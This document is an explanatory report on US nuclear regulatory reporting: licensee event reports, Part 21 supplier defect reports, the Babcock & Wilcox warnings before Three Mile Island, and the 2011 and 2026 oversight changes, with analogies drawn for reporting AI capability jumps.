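The other answer is that an LER is due by 31 July. The 2013 guidelines include a similar case in which a review traced a failure to an assembly mistake made 30 days earlier, which the test after that work could not have revealed. The NRC treated these findings as firm evidence that the component had been inoperable for all 30 days. If the engineers think the wear on pump A points clearly enough to the work of 2 May, the plant exceeded its limit of seven days and eight hours, and the 60-day reporting period starts with the technician's discovery on 1 June.

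The licensee might also dispute the starting date. If the engineers needed until 22 June to establish the cause, the licensee could argue that it discovered the breach only then, which would move the deadline to 21 August. That argument is weaker because the technician had seen the worn bearing three weeks earlier.

A second discovery could shorten the deadline from weeks to hours. If staff inspect pump B at 4 p.m. on 1 June and find it inoperable for the same reason, the system has lost its safety function. The licensee must call by midnight and also file an LER.

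If a licensee carries out a required test late and finds a fault, the NRC instead presumes that the fault arose when the test was due, unless firm evidence points to another time. This prevents the licensee from automatically benefiting from its own delay. Under a similar AI rule, if a developer postponed a required test, the regulator could presume that the model already had the capability on the day the test was due.

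### Why the NRC keeps rewriting the guidance

The 2013 guidelines replaced versions from 1984, 1998 and 2000. Ambiguities in the 2000 version had led to several disputes that the NRC could not settle quickly. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, objected to the draft. It had told NRC staff at several meetings over two years that the changes went well beyond clarification, and it argued that some went beyond the rules themselves. When a criterion is vague, a new example in the guidance can change what licensees have to report almost as much as an amendment to the rule would.

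The 2014 supplement, NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72(b)(3)(xiii)*, addressed the word "major" in the 1983 criterion on lost emergency capabilities. The staff acknowledged that neither the original notice nor the earlier guidance had made clear how much had to fail. Much of the 2013 text still relied on engineering judgment, which they said could lead to inconsistent reporting.

The 2013 guidelines called for a report if the plant lost the ability for more than an hour to alert "a large segment of the population" in the surrounding emergency planning zone, but gave no number. Earlier notifications had reported the loss of 12 out of 40 warning sirens in one case and 28 out of 54 in another. After discussions with the NRC, NEI wrote a guide that set the threshold at about 25% of the zone's population. The threshold was based on population rather than the number of sirens because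 a few sirens in a town may cover more residents than many in the countryside.

The NRC endorsed the guide as an alternative to its own text, so licensees could still choose the older approach. The agency called 25% reasonable and judged that it would probably not need to act at once on a smaller loss, but it did not calculate the figure from accident risks. The main benefit was that each plant could work out in advance which combinations of failed sirens would require a call. The guide used the same method for instruments. If staff had several ways to detect a particular emergency condition, they did not have to report losing some of them as long as one still worked, even if it was slower.

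The September 2024 supplement changed the meaning of discovery for seriously degraded and unanalysed conditions. It followed a 2018 petition from NEI to amend 50.72, and the NRC reviewed data on submitted and retracted reports and held a public meeting before drafting it (Federal Register, 2024). In *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72(b)(3)(ii)* (2024), NRC staff wrote that starting the clock at the first sign of trouble could lead to more calls and retractions than under other criteria, creating unwarranted work for both sides.

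If staff can readily see that such a condition exists, the clock still starts when it occurs or when they find it. If they need further evaluation, the clock now starts, under the final wording, when they complete the evaluation that supports the condition's existence. In NRC's April 2024 draft of the supplement, the clock instead started when the evaluation "supports" that conclusion, which could arguably have happened before the evaluation was finished.

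One example shows how much the NRC's position changed. Tests at a shut-down plant had confirmed four leaks in the fuel and suggested 12 more. In the 2013 version, the licensee notified the NRC because the damage seemed widespread, then retracted the notification when further tests found no additional failures, and the NRC approved of the retraction. In the 2024 version, on the same facts, the NRC wrote that the licensee would not have had to call while the analysis continued. The supplement also replaced the section of the 2013 guidelines that advised reporting when in doubt, and did not repeat that advice.

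The new definition would have prevented an unnecessary call in that case. But if the 12 suspected leaks had been real, the NRC would have learned of them only after the analysis. The supplement sets no maximum time for that analysis and requires only that the work match the problem's potential importance for safety. A similar definition for AI could allow a long delay, because a developer can nearly always say that it needs more tests to understand a surprising score.

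Further changes are likely. In its analysis of the proposed changes to 50.72, the NRC said it would publish a draft Revision 4 of the guidelines with the proposed rule.

### The design and limits behind each judgment

All these decisions depend on documents written before the event. A condition can be "unanalysed" only because the licensee has a safety analysis of the conditions engineers did consider. Staff can call a pump inoperable because the plant's documents define what the pump must do. The technical specifications set the seven days in the bearing example. The 300 failed fuel rods were plainly reportable because engineers had projected no more than 12.

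Whether a failure is reportable can depend more on a plant's safety analysis and technical specifications than on the equipment that failed. For example, many boiling-water reactors have a backup cooling system called reactor core isolation cooling. If a plant's safety analysis relies on that system to deal with a particular accident, and the technical specifications include it, the NRC requires a report under the safety-function criterion when it fails. The same failure is not reportable under that criterion at a plant whose analysis does not rely on the system.

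The developer in the opening example has no comparable documents. It knows the model's score rose from two exercises to 31, but it has no approved analysis of what the model should be able to do and no licensed limit to compare the new score with. An AI rule that borrowed a phrase such as "significantly degrades safety" would therefore also have to set a baseline for judging the change.

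## Reporting a defect in a supplied part or service

Part 21 measures deviations against the contract, so a supplier can detect one by comparing the finished part with the order. It is harder to decide whether the deviation endangers anyone. A company that makes valve stems, for example, may not know which valve a stem went into or what that valve has to do in an accident. Many of the rule's duties and deadlines exist to get the question to someone who can answer it.

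### Who must report

eCFR's *Part 21—Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* applies to licensees, to companies that build nuclear facilities or supply basic components for them, and to companies that seek or hold NRC approval for a standard reactor design. It also binds their directors and responsible officers. A responsible officer is a president, a vice-president or anyone else with executive authority over the work. About 12,000 licensees and other organisations fell within the rule's scope in 1992, according to NRC's *Request for OMB Review*, a filing with the White House budget office.

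Safety-related design, analysis, inspection, testing and consulting count as basic components, so a mistake in a calculation can be reportable, just as a crack in a pump casing can. The NRC's public log, *Part 21 Reports*, includes several interim reports from one nuclear operator about an error in software for analysing electrical systems.

Section 21.31 of NRC's *Part 21—Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* extends the duty down the supply chain by requiring purchase documents to state that Part 21 applies. If a valve maker accepts an order with this notice and then buys steel for the stem as a basic component, it must put the same notice in its order to the steel supplier.

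Part 21 exempts companies that sell commercial-grade items, such as a standard relay used in both factories and nuclear plants. Before a plant can use the relay in a safety system, someone has to identify the features that matter for its safety function and check them by inspection, testing or analysis. The manufacturer, the licensee or a third company can carry out this process, called dedication, and whoever does so takes on the Part 21 duties for that item. Without this arrangement, the NRC would have to regulate every maker of relays and bolts or leave those parts outside the reporting system.

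People and companies not covered by the rule may also report a suspected defect. Under the rule, the NRC will withhold their names as far as the law allows, and its offices will accept collect calls.

### From deviation to defect

A problem has to pass several tests before the supplier must report it as a defect. Take a stainless steel valve stem for which the purchase document sets a minimum strength:

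| What the supplier finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| The stem is weaker than usual but meets the minimum | There is no deviation |
| The stem is below the minimum, and neither it nor any like it has left the factory | There is a deviation but no defect, because the main definition covers only delivered components |
| A delivered stem is below the minimum, but an evaluation shows that it could carry any load the plant might put on it | There is a deviation but no defect. The supplier keeps the evaluation and need not report |
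| A delivered stem is below the minimum and could buckle in an accident, causing a major loss of protection for the public | There is a defect, and the supplier must report it |

The supplier must judge the hazard as if the problem would "remain uncorrected". Replacing the stem therefore doesn't remove the duty to report the defect, which matters because other plants may have stems from the same batch.

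The definition of a substantial safety hazard gives no probability or percentage for a "major reduction" in protection, so two engineers can agree on a stem's strength and still disagree about whether its failure would create such a hazard. They can apply the early tests by comparing a measurement with the contract, but the last test requires knowledge of the plant and a judgment about how large the reduction in protection would be.

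Checking a part against its contract also misses mistakes in the contract itself. If the purchaser ordered the wrong grade of steel and the supplier delivered it, the stem matches the order, so there is no deviation even though the stem may be dangerous. Other parts of the rule catch some of these cases by covering errors in a standard design that the NRC has certified or approved, and any circumstance involving a basic component that could contribute to a plant exceeding one of its safety limits. Part 21 also covers a failure to comply, meaning a breach of the law, an NRC rule or a licence that relates to a substantial safety hazard. The deadlines are the same as for a defect.

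### The slowest lawful report

Amendments that took effect in October 1991 set time limits for evaluating potential defects and for passing information from suppliers to purchasers, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-76* (1991). The current limits are in section 21.21, *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* (eCFR).

Suppose a pump maker has delivered shafts to several plants. On Thursday 8 January 2026, its quality department completes a form recording that the shafts are softer than the orders required and that this might matter for safety. If the company takes all the time that the rule allows, the report proceeds as follows:

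| Step | Limit | Latest date | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Starts when the company completes the form | 8 January | 0 |
| Finish the evaluation | 60 days after discovery | 9 March | 60 |
| Inform a director or responsible officer | Five working days after the evaluation ends | 16 March | 67 |
| Give the NRC first notice | Two days after the officer receives the information | 18 March | 69 |
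| Send the NRC a written report | 30 days after the officer receives the information | 15 April | 97 |

A public holiday within the five working days would push each later date back by a day. The last two limits overlap because both run from when the officer receives the information. The wording is slightly untidy here, since the clause on first notice cites the paragraph about evaluation instead of the one about informing the officer. Section 53.605, a newer rule with the same deadlines, cites the paragraph about informing the officer for both limits, which supports counting both from when the officer is informed.

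A company may lawfully wait until day 69 to report only if it needed the time, because it must evaluate a deviation and tell an officer the result "as soon as practicable". The 1974 Act is stricter still and requires notifying the NRC immediately. In its 1992 filing, the NRC described this duty as immediate once someone has determined that a hazard could exist, which leaves room for an evaluation first. That reading fits an officer who hears nothing until the engineers finish, but it is harder to apply to a vice-president who attends the test meetings in January and can already see that the shafts will fail.

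The company gives first notice by fax, which the rule prefers, or by telephone. If it sends a fax, it should call the Operations Center to check that the fax arrived. The written report must then give the following, as far as the company knows it:

- the component, its maker, the nature of the defect and the hazard it could create;
- the date on which the company obtained the information;
- how many of the components exist, and where they are, including those still in production;
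- the correction, who is responsible for it and how long it will take;
- any advice the company has given or will give to purchasers.

The count and locations let the NRC see how far a problem may have spread. They have no real equivalent in an LER, which concerns events at one plant.

### Interim reports

A company that can't finish its evaluation within 60 days must send the NRC a written interim report by day 60. The report should describe the deviation and state when the evaluation will end. The rule doesn't limit how late that date can be. If the pump maker chose 1 June as its end date, its first notice of a defect could lawfully reach the NRC on 10 June, day 153, and its written report on 8 July, day 181.

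The NRC would at least know about the soft shafts by 9 March. A company that finishes its evaluation on day 60 and finds a defect has until day 69 to report it, so a company that is still unsure has to report sooner. If the evaluation ends within the 60 days and finds no defect, the NRC may never hear of the deviation.

Reporting now often begins with an interim report. The NRC's log lists 22 separate matters for 2025, and 13 of them opened with a document labelled as an interim report or notification. Some evaluations end soon afterwards. On 22 May 2025, for example, the reactor supplier Framatome filed an interim report about a circuit breaker, and it filed a notification of a defect a week later.

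Others last much longer. On 23 June 2024 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, filed an interim report on a valve in a high-pressure coolant injection system. It sent updates in August and November. The log entry that records the problem as a defect is dated 10 July 2025, more than a year after the first report, and the utility's final evaluation followed in May 2026. The utility was a licensee and the valve was in its own plant, so ignorance of how the part was used can't explain the delay.

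In 1992 the NRC expected about 150 written reports of defects and 50 interim reports a year. The 22 matters for 2025 are far fewer, though the log leaves out defects that licensees described only in LERs, which the NRC lists separately. Fewer reports could mean better parts, fewer orders for nuclear components or more unreported defects, and we can't tell which from the totals.

### Discovery as a completed document

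For an LER, the 60 days start when a technician first sees the problem. Part 21 instead defines discovery as "the completion of the documentation first identifying" a deviation or failure to comply that might be associated with a substantial safety hazard. In the pump example, an inspector might have measured the soft shafts on 18 December and taken three weeks to finish the form. The first notice on 18 March would then come 90 days after the measurement.

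Tying the clock to a document makes sense because a factory may record many small departures from its drawings in a week, most of which have nothing to do with safety. A dated form also lets an NRC inspector count from a fixed point without having to establish who suspected what, and when.

But the company decides when to complete the form and how to word it. If the form describes the shafts only as slightly out of tolerance, the clock might not start. The company must evaluate deviations as soon as practicable, which discourages deliberate delay, and must have written procedures for this work, which the NRC can inspect. The rule doesn't set a number of days for completing the form, though. An AI rule with the same definition would start the clock when someone finished a memo about the model's jump from two hacking exercises to 31, no matter how long ago the test results came in.

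### When the supplier cannot judge the hazard

A supplier may decide that it cannot evaluate a deviation, usually because it doesn't know enough about how its customers use the part. It must then tell those customers about the deviation within five working days of that decision, so that they can evaluate it. It does not have to tell the NRC at the same time.

The rule sets no separate deadline for making the decision. If the pump maker worked on the problem until day 60 before giving up, its customers might not hear until day 67. Each customer would then have its own 60 days, counted from its own discovery. For an operating plant the wait might be much shorter, because a licensee that found that the soft shafts had disabled a safety system would have to telephone the NRC within eight hours.

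Licensees report problems in parts that other companies supplied. On 4 February 2026, the D.C. Cook plant notified the NRC that a circuit breaker refurbishment kit supplied by the electrical company ABB contained the wrong spring. The plant sent its written report on 3 March.

A warning can pass down the supply chain only if each company knows who bought its products. In the summer of 2026, ABB's report to the NRC on an electric motor for operating safety-related valves listed the affected plants as "Unknown". ABB had sold the motor to Flowserve's Limitorque business, which makes the devices that open and close valves. ABB could give the motor's serial number and describe damage to the winding insulation, but it had not received the motor back for inspection. Flowserve would be the obvious company to ask where the motor went. In a longer chain, the warning could stop at any of the intermediate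 companies.

### Valve steel in 2026

A case from early 2026 shows the supplier's side. Fisher Controls, an Iowa valve maker owned by the engineering company Emerson, found that some stainless steel bar was weaker than the industry standard for that grade allows. Fisher had used the steel in valve plugs and stems, the moving parts that control flow. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 23, 2026* (2026) describes Fisher's dealings with Curtiss-Wright, which appears to have supplied the metal.

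| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 February | Fisher notified Curtiss-Wright and asked about the cause, the extent of the problem and the correction |
| 23 March | Curtiss-Wright confirmed that the problem affected more orders |
| 21 April | Fisher filed an interim report with the NRC |
| 15 May | Fisher filed a final written notification |
| 17 May | The date by which Fisher had expected to finish its evaluation |

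In the interim report, Fisher told the NRC that it had isolated the faulty items and set aside its remaining stock of the steel. It had not decided whether there was a defect. Its engineers needed to know whether the weaker stems could buckle, which depended on how hard each customer's equipment pushed on them and on the conditions for which each plant had designed the valve. Fisher continued the evaluation itself, though it acknowledged that it needed its customers' figures to finish. It could instead have declared that it was unable to judge and left the question to them.

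NRC's *Event Notification Report for May 18, 2026* (2026) lists Salem, Brunswick, Sequoyah, Catawba and Palo Verde as the plants with orders for the suspect material. NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 22, 2026* (2026) shows that the NRC sent the interim report to the duty officers for three of its four regions when it arrived. Engineers at the five plants therefore had a public description of the material and a named contact at Fisher a little over three weeks before Fisher's final notification.

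For that notification, Fisher tested components whose recorded strength fell below the standard's minimum. In the log, the notification's subject is still a "potential deviation", as it was for the interim report. Fisher filed two days before its own target date and 87 days after it first wrote to Curtiss-Wright.

Whether the report was on time also depends on how discovery is defined. Fisher plainly knew of a problem by 17 February. Sixty days from then ended on 18 April, three days before the interim report reached the NRC. If Fisher completed its discovery document on 20 February or later, the report was on time. The deadline would have been earlier if the rule counted from the day a company first knew enough to question its supplier.

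Fisher's case closed fairly fast. NRC's *Event Notification Report for May 08, 2026* (2026) describes a longer one, in which the manufacturer RSCC Wire & Cable had sent insulated wire from one reel to nine plants before the reel failed an insulation test. RSCC filed an interim report in July 2024, a final report in August and a retraction in September. It kept sending updates after that, and by June 2026 the log contained 21 entries for the reel.

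### Records and personal liability

The NRC's guidance on telephone calls and LERs only recommends that a licensee write down why it decided not to report an event. Part 21 requires companies to keep their evaluations of all deviations for at least five years, including evaluations that found no defect. An inspector can therefore read why a company decided not to report, provided that someone recorded the deviation.

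Suppliers must keep copies of their warnings to customers for five years, and a list of the purchasers of each basic component for ten years after delivery. With this list, a company that discovers a bad batch of steel can tell which plants bought it. In 1992 the NRC said these records had to be kept beyond the government's usual three-year limit because, in its experience, defects recurred, and it could not properly review them from a shorter record.

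Under Section 21.61, directors and officers who knowingly fail to notify the NRC face a civil penalty, but only if the agency's separate rules on deliberate misconduct don't already cover their company. A licensee is itself liable to a civil penalty for failing to give notice, even if no one acted knowingly. The section sets no such penalty for an ordinary supplier company, although the NRC can take enforcement action against a firm that dedicates commercial parts. Wilful violations of the duties to report, keep records, post the rule or mention it in purchase documents can also bring criminal penalties.

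Because the penalty depends on what an officer knows, an officer might avoid hearing bad news. The five-working-day step makes this harder by requiring the company to have procedures for informing a director or responsible officer of the finding. The officer may ask someone else to send the notice but remains responsible for it. An officer who assumes that a customer has reported the defect is not exempt, because the exemption requires actual knowledge of a written notice to the NRC.

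If a company finds it impractical to post the full rule and its procedures, it can post section 206 of the 1974 Act with a notice that names the person who receives reports and lists where employees can read the documents.

### Overlap with other reports

An operating plant may discover that a part is defective because it has just failed. The plant could then have to make a telephone call, file an LER and submit a Part 21 report for the same problem. Since 1991, an appropriate report under 50.72 or 50.73 has satisfied the Part 21 duty of both the licensee and its officers. In a 1991 filing, the NRC expected about 100 fewer written Part 21 reports a year, partly because there would be less duplication.

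The shortcut can make defects harder for other plants to spot. An LER gives the maker and model of a failed component, but readers may not recognise that the same defect could exist elsewhere. The NRC helps by keeping a separate list of LERs that may contain defects, but warns that it has not verified whether each problem meets the Part 21 definition. The NRC's Inspector General has audited how the agency applies Part 21.

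Companies that want more detailed instructions can follow NEI's guide, NEI 14-09. NRC's *part 21 rulemaking* page says that the agency's Regulatory Guide 1.234 endorses Revision 1 of NEI 14-09, with clarifications, as an acceptable way to evaluate and report defects. The NRC issued the current revision of Regulatory Guide 1.234 in March 2024, according to NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2024). The rule may change soon because the overhaul gHale reported in September 2026 would also "clarify and update" the requirements for reporting defects.

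For plants licensed under the new Part 53, section 53.605 imposes a parallel duty on companies that hold a construction permit or a licence to manufacture reactors. It also covers holders of a combined construction and operating licence until the NRC clears the plant to operate. The eCFR text sets the same deadlines as Part 21, allows first notice by email, and requires companies to keep evaluations for at least ten years, twice as long as Part 21 does.

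Section 53.605 also requires a company to report a significant breakdown in its quality assurance programme that could have produced a defect in a basic component, even if it produced no defective part. If a laboratory has been certifying steel with a badly calibrated machine, the NRC can learn of it before anyone knows whether a weak stem reached a plant. An AI developer could similarly discover that a fault in its testing software had been hiding what its models could do. A rule that covered only measured capability jumps would not require a report until the developer had fixed the software and rerun the tests.

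## Reports that were never made, and how they come to light

About a month after Part 21 took effect, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the Three Mile Island reactors, warned the company's licensing manager that plant operators could damage a core by making a particular mistake. The manager agreed that this was a safety concern, but the company told neither the NRC nor the plants that used its reactors. Thirteen months after the warning, operators at Three Mile Island made that mistake.

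### The warnings at Babcock & Wilcox

The concern arose from an incident in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with another of the company's reactors. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Pressure in the cooling system fell, but the water level rose in the tank that controls the pressure. The system appeared to have plenty of water, so operators cut back the emergency water supply. The incident had no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% power and staff closed a second valve after about 20 minutes.

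At Three Mile Island, where a relief valve also stuck open, operators reduced the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Leaving it at full flow would have prevented the damage to the core. Several people had seen the danger, or gaps in the company's knowledge of such leaks, between the two events:

| When | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1977 | A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that operators lacked adequate instructions about keeping the emergency water running | The company did not evaluate the problem under its Part 21 procedure |
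| January 1978 | An NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake | The NRC did not alert the plants |
| February 1978 | An engineer named Dunn wrote to the Babcock & Wilcox licensing manager about the same problem | The manager referred it to another section |
| May 1978 | Babcock & Wilcox received an analysis of small leaks by an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a customer | The company did not evaluate it under the procedure. The NRC also had the analysis and did not alert the plants |
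| November 1978 | Senior Babcock & Wilcox engineers knew that the company had not done two required analyses of small leaks | The company did not put either through the procedure before the accident |

The licensing manager, James Taylor, made the final decision on what the company reported under Part 21. His sworn testimony appears in the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island's *Transcript of Proceedings* (1979). An engineer with a safety concern was supposed to fill in a form and send it to Taylor, whose section would then start an evaluation and track it on a status board.

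Dunn had written an ordinary memorandum instead. Taylor thought it had come to the wrong section, because it concerned operating instructions, which his section didn't write. He asked a colleague to speak to the section that did. A week later, Dunn wrote again to say that he and that section had agreed on the content of new instructions. Taylor assumed the work was under way and never checked. As far as he knew, the company had not told its customers about either memorandum by the time of the accident.

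Taylor had an obvious interest in giving an innocent explanation, but Dunn's second memorandum supports the one he gave. Taylor also testified that the warning would have gone through the procedure if it had been written on the official form. He guessed that final action would have come in less than three months, well before the accident. He said yes when the commission's chairman asked whether the NRC's regulation tended to draw the company's attention to design problems instead of operators' actions.

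The memoranda became public only because the accident led to investigations. The NRC's *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980) drew on the agency's own investigations in May and November 1979 and on testimony to the President's Commission. In it, the agency accused Babcock & Wilcox of four failures involving the November 1977 memorandum, the customer's analysis and the two missing analyses. The NRC treated the lack of adequate operating instructions as a defect, although no part was faulty.

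The NRC counted a separate violation for each of the 115 days from 4 December 1978 to the accident. At $5,000 a day, the penalty would have been $575,000, but the law capped penalties at $25,000 in any 30-day period, so the NRC proposed $100,000.

In its reply, Babcock & Wilcox (1980) denied all four failures but paid the full amount to avoid a long dispute. It specified that the payment was only for the two missing analyses. It argued that later calculations had confirmed its engineers' original judgment about both, and that the NRC and the rest of the industry had shared its assumptions about one of them. Neither argument explains why the 1977 warning about operators' instructions never went through the procedure.

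The company had meanwhile revised the procedure so that staff would process a safety concern received in any form. In July 1980 the NRC asked for further changes, including maximum times for evaluations. It also wanted prompt notice once a hazard looked likely to be reportable, so that questions about who would pay for the work could not delay a report. Part 21 itself gained a 60-day limit on evaluations 11 years later.

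By then, a law signed on 30 June 1980 had raised the maximum penalty from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation and removed the 30-day cap, as the NRC later explained in a notice on its enforcement policy. Under the new limits, the same 115 days could have cost Babcock & Wilcox up to $11.5 million.

An AI rule could start the reporting period at any written record that describes a capability jump, including a chat message or a comment beside a test result, so a message like Dunn's would count.

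### The 2011 audit

The NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal auditor, later found that companies operating plants were also leaving defects unreported. For the *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011), auditors interviewed NRC staff, resident inspectors and licensee officials between July and December 2010. They also searched a year of LERs for defective parts that licensees had not reported under Part 21, and read control room logs from three reactors.

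| Evidence | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NRC staff's own review of LERs | December 2009 to September 2010 | 24 LERs had Part 21 implications but no report under Part 21 |
| Auditors' review of LERs | June 2009 to June 2010 | 11 LERs described apparent defects with no sign of a Part 21 evaluation or report. NRC staff agreed about five |
| Control room logs from three reactors | Last quarter of 2009 | For every reported failure of a safety-related component, several others fell below the threshold for an event report |
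| Interviews with seven senior resident inspectors | 2010 | Four described licensees that did nothing further under Part 21 after deciding that no event report was due |
| Interviews and analysis of licensees' practices | 2010 | Licensees with at least 28% of operating reactors normally reported defects only when the event rules also required a report |

Adding the 24 and the 11 could count some LERs twice, because the two reviews cover overlapping periods. In the other six cases, NRC staff either disagreed with the auditors or could not decide from the information in the LER.

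In all of these cases, the NRC had at least received an LER about the event, though without a clear warning that the part was defective. Neither review of LERs could find a defect that had not yet caused a reportable event, so the counts probably leave out many unreported defects.

The 28% is about 29 of the 104 reactors then operating. Suppose a badly made pump shaft broke during a test at one of those plants while the second pump still worked. The event rules would not require a report. Under the auditors' reading of the 1974 Act, the licensee would still have to report the defect if the same fault could create a substantial safety hazard, perhaps by disabling both pumps at another plant. A licensee that followed the narrower reading would replace the shaft without telling anyone outside the company.

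These licensees had some reason to think they were complying. When the NRC amended Part 21 in 1991, it said that evaluating an event was enough to meet the Part 21 duty if the event was not reportable under 50.72 or 50.73. Its guidelines from 2000 allowed one possible exception, for "parts on the shelf" that a plant had not yet installed. Some resident inspectors read the rule the same way. The auditors concluded that these statements conflicted with the Act, which covers defects that could cause a hazard as well as those that already have.

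NRC inspectors were unlikely to correct the problem. They had a procedure for checking compliance with Part 21, but nothing in the routine inspection programme prompted them to use it. The NRC had not fined a plant licensee for failing to report a defect in at least eight years. It was also declining to cite possible violations until someone clarified the rule, and one case had been pending for two years.

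Lochbaum (2011) described the gaps in enforcement as serious in *Inspector General Faults NRC for Not Enforcing Safety Regulations*. The article appeared on the blog of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC. The auditors were more cautious. They concluded that incomplete reporting could reduce the margin of safety, but did not link it to any accident or injury.

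### The abandoned rule change

The auditors recommended revising Part 21 to fully match the 1974 Act, issuing interim guidance, correcting the event reporting guidelines, updating the original 1977 guidance on Part 21, and adding Part 21 checks to the routine inspection programme.

The NRC began work on a new rule. In *Public Availability of the Draft Regulatory Basis* (2012), it approved the release of a paper explaining the case for the rule before a public meeting planned for January 2013. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations* (2014) shows that three of the five recommendations, including the rule change, were still open in August 2014.

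The staff ended the rulemaking in April 2016 on the Commission's instructions. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations* (2018) records that the Inspector General accepted new guidance instead, including the NRC's endorsement of the industry's own guide to Part 21. The last recommendations were closed in April 2018, seven years after the audit.

However, the clause added in 1991 is still in the rule. A drafter who lets one report satisfy two duties should state what happens when the first duty doesn't require a report. Otherwise, an AI developer might conclude that a capability jump needs no report because it caused no incident.

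### Why companies fail to report

A report may be missing because a company hid the problem, read the rule too narrowly, or did not recognise what it had found. The evidence is strongest for narrow reading, because licensees told the auditors they did this, and the 28% is a minimum. However, that evidence dates from 2010, before the NRC issued its new guidance.

The evidence that companies fail to recognise reportable problems consists of detailed cases, including Babcock & Wilcox and the licensee that in 1985 treated a series of sticking control rods as unrelated failures. These cases show how the mistake happens but not how often, since a company can't list problems whose importance it has missed.

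Deliberate concealment does occur. The operator of Davis-Besse, for example, gave the NRC false information about the reactor's condition before workers found severe corrosion in 2002. No one knows how common concealment is, because successful concealment leaves no case to count. Enforcement totals don't measure it either. *Up & Atom*, a blog by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, but these totals cover many kinds of violation and include some actions against individuals or companies without a licence.

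### Estimating what inspectors miss

Two independent searches of the same records can give a rough estimate of how many unreported defects both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 and a second finds 10, including 5 that the first also found. The second reviewer found a quarter of the first reviewer's defects. If the second reviewer also found about a quarter of all the defects, there are about 40 in total. Together the reviewers found 25, so they missed about 15. The true number would probably be higher, because both reviewers tend to notice the same obvious defects.

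The 2011 audit doesn't allow this calculation because its two reviews of licensee event reports covered different periods, and the auditors did not publish how many cases appeared in both. An AI regulator could plan for the calculation by having two teams check the same sample of a developer's test records.

NRC inspection data offer indirect evidence that inspectors miss problems. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) separates minor problems that inspectors found from those noticed only because they affected equipment or operations. The number found by inspectors fell much more steeply than the other number from 2015 to 2020, then rose more sharply until 2024. NRC staff attributed the low point in 2020 to the pandemic's effect on inspections, and part of the earlier fall to changes in how inspectors decided which problems were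 worth recording.

NRC regions also differed in how many minor findings they recorded, with the gap peaking in 2013. The number of recorded problems therefore depends on how hard inspectors look and what they choose to record, as well as on the condition of the plants. These figures cover all kinds of safety problems, so they can't show how many reports were missing.

### How a missing report is discovered

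The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. They watch daily work, follow up on events and read the plant's records. The most useful records are often in the corrective action programme, the plant's internal system for recording problems and tracking repairs. If a licensee decides not to report a failed pump, its staff still have to repair it, so the failure will usually appear in the programme, a control room log or a work order. An inspector can then compare that record with the reporting criteria.

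Inspections of how plants find and correct their problems produced 972 findings over the ten years that NRC staff reviewed, more than any other inspection procedure. Twelve were serious enough for a "white" rating, one step above the lowest, and none of those came from the large team inspections held every two years. NRC staff concluded that inspectors were more likely to discover significant problems during daily inspections and when following up on particular issues. The totals include many problems unrelated to reporting, but they support giving inspectors regular access to internal records. Outside assessors working inside AI companies would need the same access to test results and internal messages.

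The NRC gives suppliers less attention than plants. It inspects suppliers' quality assurance and follows up allegations, but its resident inspectors work at plants. The warnings at Babcock & Wilcox stayed in company files that no resident inspector would have read.

Employees may know about problems that don't appear in the records. Under 10 CFR 50.7, licensees and their contractors may not dismiss or otherwise punish a worker for raising a safety concern with the employer or the NRC. A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor, and the NRC can fine the company or act against its licence. This protection matters most when managers want to conceal a problem. It would have done little at Babcock & Wilcox, where the engineers spoke up and their managers did not follow through.

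The rule that sets the two-working-day limit, 10 CFR 50.9, also sets a standard of completeness and accuracy "in all material respects" for information that a licensee gives the NRC and for records that NRC rules require it to keep. A licensee that files an LER on time but leaves out a known failure can still violate the rule. The rule also makes it riskier to alter a log to hide an event, because the false entry is a separate offence.

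Penalties deter concealment only if the company expects to be caught. If a report would lead to $1 million in repairs and lost output, and the NRC discovers one missing report in 20, a company that cared only about money would stay silent unless the penalty was more than $20 million. Few companies decide on money alone, and a licensee can also lose its licence or its reputation. Even so, large maximum fines are a poor substitute for inspection, especially if the regulator goes eight years without imposing one.

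### The 2026 cut in inspection hours

In March 2026 the NRC approved the largest reduction in routine reactor inspection since the current programme began in 2000. Its staff had proposed cutting direct inspection at a typical plant from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, or about 38% (Nuclear News, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, 2026).

Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes the 38% as a cut in safety inspection, alongside a 50% cut in security inspection. But NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) says the 38% also includes changes made in 2025 and proposed changes to security inspection, so the cut in safety inspection alone may be somewhat different.

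A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, had required the NRC to identify improvements to its inspections, and a 2025 executive order told it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC staff's case for the cut rested on 25 years of plant performance:

- The yearly number of accident precursors had fallen by about 60%.
- Emergency shutdowns since 2020 were running at about half the rate of the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise.
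- Inspection findings above the lowest level had averaged about 70% fewer a year since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014.
- Required inspection hours had fallen by only about 7% since 2000.

The data on shutdowns are the most convincing, because a company can hardly hide that a large reactor has stopped. The other two measures depend partly on the system that the NRC is cutting. Its analysts look for precursors in LERs, so missing reports would lower that count, and inspection findings depend on inspectors. The staff also acknowledged that these trends could not establish exactly how many inspection hours the NRC needs. Plants achieved this record under the heavier programme, so it can't show how they will perform under a lighter one.

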